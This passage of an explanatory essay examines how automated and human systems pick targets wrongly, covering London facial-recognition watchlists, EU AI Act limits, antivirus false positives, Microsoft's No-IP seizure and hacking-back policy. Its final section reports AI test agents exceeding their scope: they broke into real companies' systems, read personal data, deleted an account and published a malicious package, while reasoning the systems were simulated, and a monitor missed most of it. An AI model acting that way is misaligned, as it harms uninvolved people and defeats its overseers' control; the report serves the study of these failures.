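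| Rail police in London, reported September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | none directly | – |

The Croydon figures come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The rail figures, including the trial's reported cost of £320,000, come from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

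The choice of watchlist and location probably explains why the Croydon trial led to 173 arrests and the railway trial to none, since the cameras scanned similar numbers of people and made equally few false matches in both. Police said that more than 60% of those arrested in Croydon had committed their offences there, which suggests that the cameras work best near where the people on the list live and spend time. Choosing locations according to who is on the list, as the Court of Appeal suggested, therefore seems to make policing more effective as well as being legally sound.

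As evidence of benefit, the police cite these arrests, which include people wanted for rape and kidnap, and a fall in crime. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the Met reported 10.5% less crime in Croydon than a year earlier, and 21% fewer offences linked to violence against women and girls. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence of benefit, because the police chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate, and crime often falls after an unusually bad year anyway. A comparison with similar districts that had no cameras would help.

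Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force called the imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was so small, but that is open to doubt. Even if 40% of the people passing the cameras were Black, eight or more of ten random false alerts would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. Black people made up 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census. The share is higher in some of the districts where the police use the cameras, but it would have to be much higher for the result to be unsurprising.

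Black passers-by can face a disproportionate share of false alerts even if the software recognises Black faces as accurately as others. If Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, Black passers-by have more people to be mistaken for. The imbalance then starts with the choice of whom to list, and better software would reduce the number of false alerts without distributing them more fairly.

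The Met says none of its false alerts that year led to an arrest, but a false match in Detroit did lead to one. In January 2020 police there arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. They had used software to search a database for faces similar to one in a blurry still from the shop's security video, and it returned his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor then picked Williams out of a set of six photographs, although she had seen the theft only on the same video.

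This was a search of recorded video, but the same mistake could happen with live recognition. The police treated the contractor's choice as confirmation of the software's match. But software that searches for similar faces will tend to put a lookalike in front of the witness, so the contractor's choice was hardly independent of the match. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

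### Categories that stretch

Police can also expand a watchlist from people they want to arrest to people they only want to check. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, officers used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their orders or failing to notify the police. The other 79 matches may also have been correct. Supporters could reasonably call these checks supervision of people who pose a known risk, but supervision is a different purpose from finding fugitives.

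Immigration enforcement extends watchlists further beyond crime. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes Home Office documents that provide for live facial recognition in administrative immigration enforcement. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that incorrect records could cause people to be wrongly flagged. If a database wrongly shows that somebody's permission to stay has expired, the system may flag them even though the camera recognises them correctly every time, an error similar to the one behind the Minab strike.

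The government now plans to legislate specifically for police use of live facial recognition. After a consultation that closed in February 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced specific powers and duties and a new independent oversight body. In extreme cases, the body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The law would also require use to be proportionate and intelligence-led.

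According to a Home Office press release, this would mean using facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". The eventual law may be stricter, but this wording is weaker than the test the Court of Appeal mentioned in 2020, which was reasonable grounds to think that listed people *will* be present. In a city of nine million, a wanted person could be present almost anywhere. The word "wanted" also leaves out missing people, and does not obviously cover the Carnival checks or administrative immigration work.

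William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and public surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans on 17 November. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and how much of the oversight would be in the statute itself. He had also seen practice differ between police forces. The government had not yet introduced to Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework.

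Deployment is expanding ahead of the bill. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, and the Met planned to have fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

### The European Union's answer

The EU put its answer to the "who" question in the law itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned police from using real-time biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

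- to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable
- to locate or identify somebody suspected of one of 16 listed kinds of offence, if the country concerned punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years

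The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use beforehand, except in an emergency, when the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. The police can use the system only in member states that have passed their own law permitting it.

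These rules are much stricter than Britain's. The South Wales list of every local suspect would break them because it included people suspected of minor crimes. The checks at the Carnival would probably break them too, since most of the people stopped were not suspected of a new offence. Under these rules, a shoplifter could walk past the cameras without being identified, a disadvantage to weigh against the gain in privacy.

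The categories can still be stretched. Governments can't add a kind of offence to the list by themselves, but they can raise a maximum sentence and so bring more suspects within its scope. The Act lists "sabotage" and "environmental crime" without defining them, and a government that disliked a protest movement could try to classify its members' actions as sabotage. The list also includes participation in a criminal organisation involved in the other listed offences. Investigators may have to infer participation from a suspect's contacts, which carries some of the same risks as inferring membership of an armed group from telephone records.

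The first two purposes can also be read broadly. Police may treat an adult who has fled a violent partner as a missing person if the partner reports them missing. A terrorist threat need only be genuine and foreseeable, so a police chief could argue that almost any large public event in a tense year qualifies. The judge who authorises the use is the main protection against such readings, and how well this works depends largely on how often judges refuse.

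Some uses fall outside the ban. Police who record a crowd and search the video later are subject to looser rules, although the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays so that nobody can avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The ban covers only law enforcement, which the Act defines by reference to criminal offences and public security. A purely administrative immigration check would arguably not be covered, and data-protection law would have to regulate it instead.

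### Being told, contesting and getting off

A precise category doesn't help somebody whom an official has put in it by mistake. In November 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which placed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the US No Fly List, a secret list of people whom airlines may not carry. Police at San Francisco airport handcuffed and detained her the following January, and she spent nearly nine years trying to correct the mistake.

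She sued, and the government fought the case while refusing to say whether she was on any list. The agent discovered his error only when lawyers questioned him under oath in 2013. In January 2014, a federal judge ordered the government to correct its records.

Ibrahim's case was extreme, but other people faced the same obstacle. Those whom airlines had turned away could apply for a review, but the letter they received neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. In June 2014 another federal judge ruled that this was unconstitutional, because people cannot rebut reasons they have not heard. The government now tells US citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding whether they are on the list, and sometimes gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons.

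South Wales Police put up notices near their cameras and handed out cards, which told people about the scanning but not about the watchlist. The Court of Appeal said that any new rules must respect the principle of neither confirming nor denying whether someone is on the list. There is a good reason for this principle, since a fugitive who learns he is listed will avoid the cameras. But the reason is much weaker once officers have stopped someone after an alert, because that person already knows. The police could then usually say which category the person was listed under and who can correct the record.

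To contest a listing, a person also needs evidence that it existed. South Wales Police deleted each watchlist within 24 hours, which protects privacy but could leave a person unable to prove they were listed. From October 2018 the force kept a record from which it could reconstruct who had been on a list on a given date. The judges treated this as a technical matter that did not settle who could be listed. But the record matters a good deal for challenging a listing afterwards, and other forces could easily keep one too.

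Officers make a new watchlist for each deployment from custody photographs and other records, so a person taken off one list can return on the next unless the underlying record is also changed. British data-protection law lets people ask the police to correct or erase data about them, and since 2017 people who were not convicted have been able to ask for the deletion of their custody photographs. The police can refuse some of these requests, for instance to protect an investigation, and people who don't know that the police use their photographs for watchlists are unlikely to ask.

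## Security software that attacked harmless files and users

Security software often acts without the human check that a police officer can make by comparing two pictures before acting on a facial-recognition alert. Malware can encrypt a company's files in minutes, and a technician may take hours to answer an alarm, so vendors decide in advance what counts as hostile and send that decision to millions of computers, often several times a day. Their mistakes usually do far less harm than a mistaken identification in war, and they are easier to study because customers complain about them.

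### How the software picks a target

The oldest way to detect malware is by signature. An analyst studies a piece of malware, picks out a pattern of bytes or other features, and adds it to a definition file that the software compares with everything on the computer. Signatures match known malware well but miss most new kinds. A pattern that is too general also matches harmless programs.

Reputation systems judge a file by its history. The software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and checks a database for how many computers have it, who published it and what other vendors concluded about it. A new program from a small developer has no history, but that proves little about whether it is harmful.

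Other tools monitor what programs do. A program that rewrites thousands of files in a few minutes may be ransomware, but a backup tool can behave in much the same way. Many products also score new files with a classifier trained on files that people or other software have labelled as harmful or harmless. Some of those labels come from earlier verdicts, so the classifier can learn their mistakes.

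With any of these methods, a vendor has to trade missed threats against false alarms. Attackers make this harder by disguising malicious files as legitimate ones, so text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) advises users to be extremely careful before deciding that an alert is wrong.

After a match, the software may delete the file or quarantine it in a locked store from which nothing can run. It may also block a program or connection, or isolate the whole computer from the network to stop an infection from spreading. An administrator can lift a block in seconds, but deleting the only copy of a file is hard to reverse. Quarantining a file also makes it unavailable to the rest of the computer, and Windows stops working if it needs that file.

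Vendors send out new definitions quickly because new malware spreads quickly, so a wrong one can reach every customer before anybody notices the mistake.

### McAfee and the Windows file

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released definition file 5958, which included a new rule for detecting a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the rule also matched svchost.exe, a valid part of Windows, according to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010).

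Windows uses svchost.exe to run many background services, including parts of its networking. Malware often hides in or behind the file for that reason, so an antivirus rule may have to distinguish an infected copy from a clean one. McAfee's rule was not specific enough to do that, according to the blog 404 Tech Support. When McAfee's software tried to remove the supposed virus, computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, Krebs on Security (2010) reported that day.

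DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that McAfee's tool for updating a whole organisation seemed to have spread the bad file faster, but could not deliver the correction because the damaged computers were offline. McAfee soon released a corrected definition file and, early that Friday, a repair tool. BetaNews' *One very false positive* points out that the affected computers could not go online to fetch the repair tool.

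McAfee first said that the rule had "passed our quality testing", according to eWeek. Its chief executive and a visiting engineer later told 404 Tech Support that an engineer working for a government defence customer had changed the test environment to match that customer's computers, and nobody had changed it back. The altered environment hid the fault on Service Pack 3. So the rule may have passed its tests, but in an environment that no longer resembled most customers' machines.

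A McAfee spokesman also told eWeek that the update had not affected companies that left a process-scanning option off, which was the default. If so, the fault hit customers who had turned on extra protection.

Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, wrongly flagged svchost.exe in November 2025. York University (2025) reported widespread effects on its computers, but these were mostly repeated notifications and perhaps some disabled webcams. A false detection does much less damage if the software leaves the file working.

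The following spring, a Defender error had more serious effects. Attackers had broken into a support portal at DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates used to authenticate websites and software, and obtained codes for certificates that could make malware look legitimate. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, according to Notebookcheck. Microsoft rushed to release a rule to catch malware signed with the stolen certificates, but the rule also matched DigiCert's root certificates, on which trust in all its other certificates depends.

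Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, dates the faulty update to 30 April. On some computers, Defender quarantined DigiCert's root certificates, so Windows could no longer confirm that websites and programs relying on them were genuine. Microsoft corrected the rule, and a later update restored the certificates. The original threat was real in this case too, but Microsoft had extended the rule from a few stolen certificates to the issuer they came from.

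### Copied verdicts

Security vendors share samples and verdicts because no single company sees all malware. An enemy or a competitor could exploit this by getting one vendor to label a harmless file as malware and waiting for others to copy the verdict.

Two former employees of Kaspersky, the Moscow security company, alleged to Reuters that for more than a decade it had secretly tricked rivals' programs into treating harmless files as malicious, and that some customers had lost important files. Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, names Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the alleged targets. The employees said that the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals that he thought were copying his software.

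The company denied the claims. Eugene Kaspersky called them ludicrous and complained that Reuters had published them without "a shred of evidence", according to Softpedia (2015). He also said his company had been a victim of such attacks.

Krebs on Security (2015) interviewed the head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, who said that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that accepted other companies' verdicts without checking them. Kaspersky had publicly described one such test in 2010. The company had labelled ten harmless files as malicious on a website where vendors compare results, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies had flagged them.

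The tests show that the weakness was real, but they do not establish that Kaspersky sabotaged anybody. They used harmless files made for the purpose, whereas the alleged campaign targeted files that customers needed, and the published evidence for that campaign came from anonymous former staff.

When vendors copy each other's verdicts, they also copy each other's errors, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Suppose that 1% of new files are malicious, and that each vendor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000. A file that one vendor flags then has about a one in ten chance of being harmless. If a second vendor examines the file independently and also flags it, that chance falls to about one in 8,000. If the second vendor simply copied the first, the chance is still one in ten. The officers who relied on the same database entry for the school in Minab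 were in the position of the vendor that copied.

### Microsoft and No-IP

Security companies sometimes act against a whole service because some of its users are criminals. No-IP provides dynamic DNS, which gives a home computer or security camera a permanent name even though its internet address keeps changing. In 2014 Microsoft was trying to shut down two botnets (networks of hijacked computers) whose operators used No-IP names.

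Microsoft applied to a federal court in Nevada on 19 June for an order against No-IP, without telling the company. The court granted it a week later and gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains. According to the announcement reproduced in MajorGeeks' *Microsoft serves federal court order to take down No-IP domains*, Microsoft planned to divert only known bad traffic.

Microsoft's servers ran into trouble soon after it took over No-IP's domains on 30 June, and it blamed a "technical error", according to Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit* (2014). No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) says that nearly five million names stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. A No-IP spokeswoman told Krebs on Security (2014) that Microsoft had taken down four million names to reach about 2,000 bad ones, or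 roughly one in 2,000.

Microsoft had told the court that No-IP repeatedly failed to prevent abuse despite public reports about it. No-IP's spokeswoman replied that Microsoft had never raised the matter with the company before the order was served at its chief executive's home at seven in the morning. The digital-rights group EFF agreed that the internet was better off without the botnets, but objected to the legal theory and the lack of notice.

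Microsoft began returning the domains after two days. The last users came back online after nearly a week, according to *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014). In the settlement, Microsoft accepted that No-IP's parent company had not knowingly taken part in the abuse.

Microsoft's list of bad names may have been quite accurate. Innocent users suffered because Microsoft took control of many more names than those on its list, then relied on a filter to separate the bad names from the rest. No-IP's engineers knew how much traffic the servers would have to carry and could have warned the judge, but the judge heard only from Microsoft.

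### Hacking back

Microsoft had a court's permission, but a company that breaks into an attacker's computer on its own authority is "hacking back", which is generally a crime in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation and makes no exception for victims. The law firm Crowell & Moring says that this act and a 2015 law on sharing threat information firmly ruled out retaliatory malware and secret entry into attackers' systems. Lawfare explains that companies may monitor their own networks and block malicious traffic there, but hacking back usually means acting on someone else's network.

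Supporters of a larger private role argue that cybercrime is growing faster than the government can respond, and that much of the necessary talent works for companies. A specialist named Gray told Defense One (2026) that police have long hired private firms for this kind of work, especially against botnets, which gives supporters a precedent.

The main objection to hacking back is that the defender may misidentify the attacker. Schneier (2026), in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, points out that the computer attacking a company may itself be controlled by another computer, in which case its owner is also a victim. A defender who wipes it harms that owner again. Attackers can also plant evidence that blames someone else, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer did. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* also describes the risk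 that private operations would disrupt police investigations.

American policy has moved towards the supporters of hacking back since 2025. That August, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licences under which governments once let private ships attack enemy ones. Congress did not act on it. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, but National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he did not mean companies running offensive campaigns, according to CyberScoop. Another White House official ruled out both hacking back and letters of marque, The Record reports.

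On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. It lets vetted American companies propose operations to spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups, and carry out those operations under federal control. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

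The administration's theory is that the companies are ordinary contractors for federal law enforcement, which the anti-hacking law exempts. Aspen Digital describes that theory but sees a resemblance to privateers, who had to post a bond. The memorandum likewise lets the departments demand a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

The memorandum defines a target by its conduct, as any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under one's direction. Officials are to assume that a group has no such tie unless clear intelligence shows one. This reverses the presumption of civilian status in war, because a group whose ties are uncertain becomes a permitted target. The rule has a practical purpose, since criminals and intelligence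 services often overlap and proof may take months. But an American company could end up attacking a foreign state's operators, and that state may not care that they had been classified as criminals.

Written approval answers part of Schneier's case, because a company can no longer decide on its own that it has found its attacker. It does less to address the problem of hijacked computers. If reviewers see only the evidence in the company's proposal, they may repeat its mistake. The memorandum also directs officials to automate parts of the programme where appropriate, which could make approvals faster without making them more careful.

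A company that goes beyond what the directors approved must stop, limit the damage and report it. The examples of this are all American, such as hitting a US citizen or a computer in the United States. An approved operation might include a hijacked computer in a foreign clinic, in which case the clause would not clearly require the company to stop. The memorandum gives injured parties no right to sue. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks who would be liable if an approved operation damaged a third party's systems.

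That uncertainty may keep the programme small. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at companies able to act at scale to stay away while the legal and operational risks are unclear. The directors' operating procedures were due by 11 October. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration was still filling the leadership posts and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

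### Allow lists, staged release and rollback

Many antivirus vendors have learned from their own accidents and now keep allow lists of files that their software must not remove, including core parts of Windows. Such a list can prevent damage even when testing misses a faulty detection rule. It should identify the exact file, not just its name, because malware can use the same name.

A vendor can also release an update in stages, first to a small share of computers and then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. McAfee's fault affected a common version of Windows, so a first batch of a few hundred ordinary office computers would almost certainly have revealed it. But a fault that affects one computer in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a first batch of 1,000. Staging also delays protection for the remaining customers, so vendors have been tempted to skip it for urgent definitions.

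The security industry adopted staged updates unevenly. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes. The company then began to stage updates of that kind.

Rollback means returning a computer to its earlier state. McAfee's repair tool suppressed the bad rule and restored svchost.exe (ABC11, *McAfee issues manual fix*, 2010), but technicians had to carry the tool to offline computers. Because a quarantined file can be restored, vendors can treat suspicious files as malicious before confirming that they are. Microsoft tells users who suspect a false alarm to submit the file for analysis and keep it in quarantine until an analyst clears it.

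The military counterpart of the allow list is the no-strike list. Both work before any harm occurs, and both must be kept current, but at Minab the no-strike list was out of date.

A commander could partly copy staged release by trying a new target profile or a lower cut-off on a few cases and investigating the results before using it on thousands. This would limit the number of people wrongly attacked, but would not protect those wrongly attacked in the trial. It also depends on learning about mistakes, and people killed by mistake cannot report the error as customers do when their computers crash.

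A death can't be rolled back. The closest substitute is to start with a reversible step, such as detaining a suspect or boarding a ship before deciding whether to sink it. In cyber operations, a company could block a server and copy its data instead of wiping it. But even a temporary block can do permanent harm if it turns out that a hospital is using the server to treat patients.

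## AI agents that attacked real companies during tests

A security test is lawful only with the owner's permission, which the tester's client normally gives in a written scope. The scope lists the systems to attack, the methods and dates allowed, and someone to call if anything goes wrong. A system that is not on the list is off limits, even if the tester can reach it and it seems to belong to the client. The client must also have the right to give permission. In 2019 officials of Iowa's state courts hired two testers to try to break into courthouses, and a county sheriff had them arrested inside one. The county argued that it owned the building and that the state could not authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later.

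In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models attacked unexpected machines they came across during tests. A human tester who finds such a machine can stop and phone the client.

### Four tests with no stated scope

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic uses before a release to measure how good a model is at hacking. The model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic switches off the filters that block hacking in its public products so that it can measure the model's full ability.

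Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, had a live internet connection that neither company knew about. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag.

Anthropic began checking its old tests after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything. In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. A wider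 search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The fourth incident was the earliest, in January 2026. An unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task because it had become impossible, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it got into a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation, changed the settings and read one person's personal information.

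During a test of an internal research model, the test environment shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then mistook neighbouring systems for other competitors' targets and broke into one that belonged to a real company. Much later it recognised a company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

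Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages, and the model then entered one company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned that its internet access was simulated.

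### The company with the right name

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions against the intended target, it still had not found the name, so it looked for anything else the company might own. It found a real company with a nearly identical name and a reachable web application. It downloaded user records, read chat histories and deleted a user's account, and stopped only when the system no longer responded. The model made the same mistake about the same company in four runs.

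Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but concluded that it was part of the exercise because of its name and because the model could reach its site from the exercise network. The second reason would have been very good in a properly sealed network, where the organisers would have put everything there themselves. But the open connection also made millions of unrelated computers reachable, so being able to reach one was no longer evidence of permission, even though nobody had changed the exercise.

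Traces of earlier intrusions may also have helped convince the model that it was attacking the intended target. It found user accounts whose names suggested a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. At one point, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the exercise's creator had added a user to the database to serve as the flag.

Researchers later paused the transcript at various points and put questions to the model. Asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, and asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When it had to divide its confidence among three descriptions of the system, it gave these averages:

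- a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers: 47%
- a system built for the exercise: 27%
- a real company with no connection to the exercise: 25%

By the agent's own estimate, there was a one in four chance that it was attacking a company that was not part of the test. A human tester with that much doubt would be expected to stop and ask.

The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it extended to a real company's production system. Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no such permission. The question strongly hints at the answer, so these replies are weak evidence of what the model had thought before, but they do show that it could work out the problem with a small prompt. Without such a prompt, in replays of the key moments, it questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

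To find out what would have stopped the attack, the researchers replayed part of the run with different evidence added. The table shows what Opus 4.7 then did to the real company's system.

| Evidence added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Left the system alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
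| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 77.1% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The registration record made hardly any difference, because the model already accepted that the company was real. The notice cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was reading. Judging by the percentages, each version was probably replayed about 48 times. If so, the true rate behind the zero in the last row could still be as high as about 6%.

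The notice worked much as the digital emblem for hospitals is supposed to, on an attacker that would respect a limit once it detected one. But the real company had no reason to post one for a test it didn't know about. The operator could have written a more effective note before the test began, with almost no effort.

### How quickly a limit fades

A note about scope at the beginning might not have been enough for a task that lasted many hours. The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, in 45% after two turns and in 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same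 pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

The original run had 1,881 actions, so a limit that loses more than half its effect in three turns is worrying. But the experiment does not show what effect a scope written into the first prompt would have had. The researchers added their reminder after Mythos 5 had started on a plan, and a model given the limits from the start might have chosen a different plan.

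An operator could repeat the scope before every risky action, or have a separate program block any address that isn't on an approved list. The program would work as well on the thousandth action as on the first. But somebody would have to put the right addresses on the list, and building it from company names could repeat Opus 4.7's mistake.

Researchers also paused the model at many points during the run and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and by the time it published the package it was close to zero. The figure rose again to about 40% after the software compressed the record of the conversation for the second time. The compression may have removed some of the arguments that had led Mythos 5 to conclude that nothing was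 real, much as compression had removed the user's restriction in the OpenClaw case.

Another experiment tested whether the model could have recognised the evidence. Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

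Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The researchers asked the fresh copies whether each result looked real, while nobody had asked Mythos 5 during the run. Anthropic had also told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access. It is reasonable for anyone who trusts such a statement to explain away a few odd signs, but less so when there are hundreds.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse in the replays with edited evidence. When about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when the signs of a real internet were stronger. Yet it went ahead about 45% of the time in both versions. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

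### Mistaken, or reckless?

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the models' false belief that the real systems they encountered were part of the exercise. The models had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own when it recognised that it was dealing with a real company.

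A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment calls these "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In it, Anthropic concedes that its first report relied too heavily on what Claude had said about its own beliefs.

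Replays also made the newest model's decision to stop less reassuring. When researchers replayed the moment at which it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if a model that has justified ignoring one warning is likely to ignore the next, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

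Some evidence still supports the false-belief explanation. The research model abandoned its task in every replay in which researchers offered it a way to quit without penalty soon after its target went down. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's instructions were also false, which gave the models a reason to distrust what they saw.

But a false belief about the internet cannot explain the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real. It also does not easily explain a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August. In that test, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

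The revised explanation therefore fits the evidence better, at least for Mythos 5, but the explanation is more tentative about whether the model was dishonest. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that try to read a model's internal state also detected some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic treats these as weak evidence because the tools can produce false readings.

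The operational failure is still just as important, because a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, however reckless the models were. The choice of explanation matters more for the next test, where a model may have internet access for good reasons and have to respect a boundary by itself.

Anthropic made both assessments of its own models, so an outside opinion would be valuable. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its systems as employees have. METR had apparently not published any findings on the incidents by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's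 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines a different document and relies on that document alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review.

### Would newer models stay in scope?

The September assessment also tested whether other models would behave the same way. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

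The two newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but comparing them only with Mythos 5 overstates their improvement. Opus 4.7 scored 22% on the same test and Opus 4.6 scored 21%, so Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model between two better generations. The improvement was more convincing in a second set of tasks, which no model could finish without probing or breaking out of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

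The testing software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages do not predict how often a model would attack somebody in ordinary use. Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they had also said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But a model that behaves badly whenever it thinks a situation is fake is safe only if it can reliably recognise a real one, and the four incidents are strong evidence that it can't.

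Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now considers it a mistake to have released a version trained without impossible tasks. It had trained another version on some of these tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure, but chose the released version partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, a copy that received more training on such tasks showed less biased reasoning than the released model, with a median score of 2 against 4 on a scale where 10 is worst.

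The company also checked whether its monitoring software would have detected the attacks. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor had relied on Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated, as the officers reviewing Minab relied on the database entry they were supposed to check.

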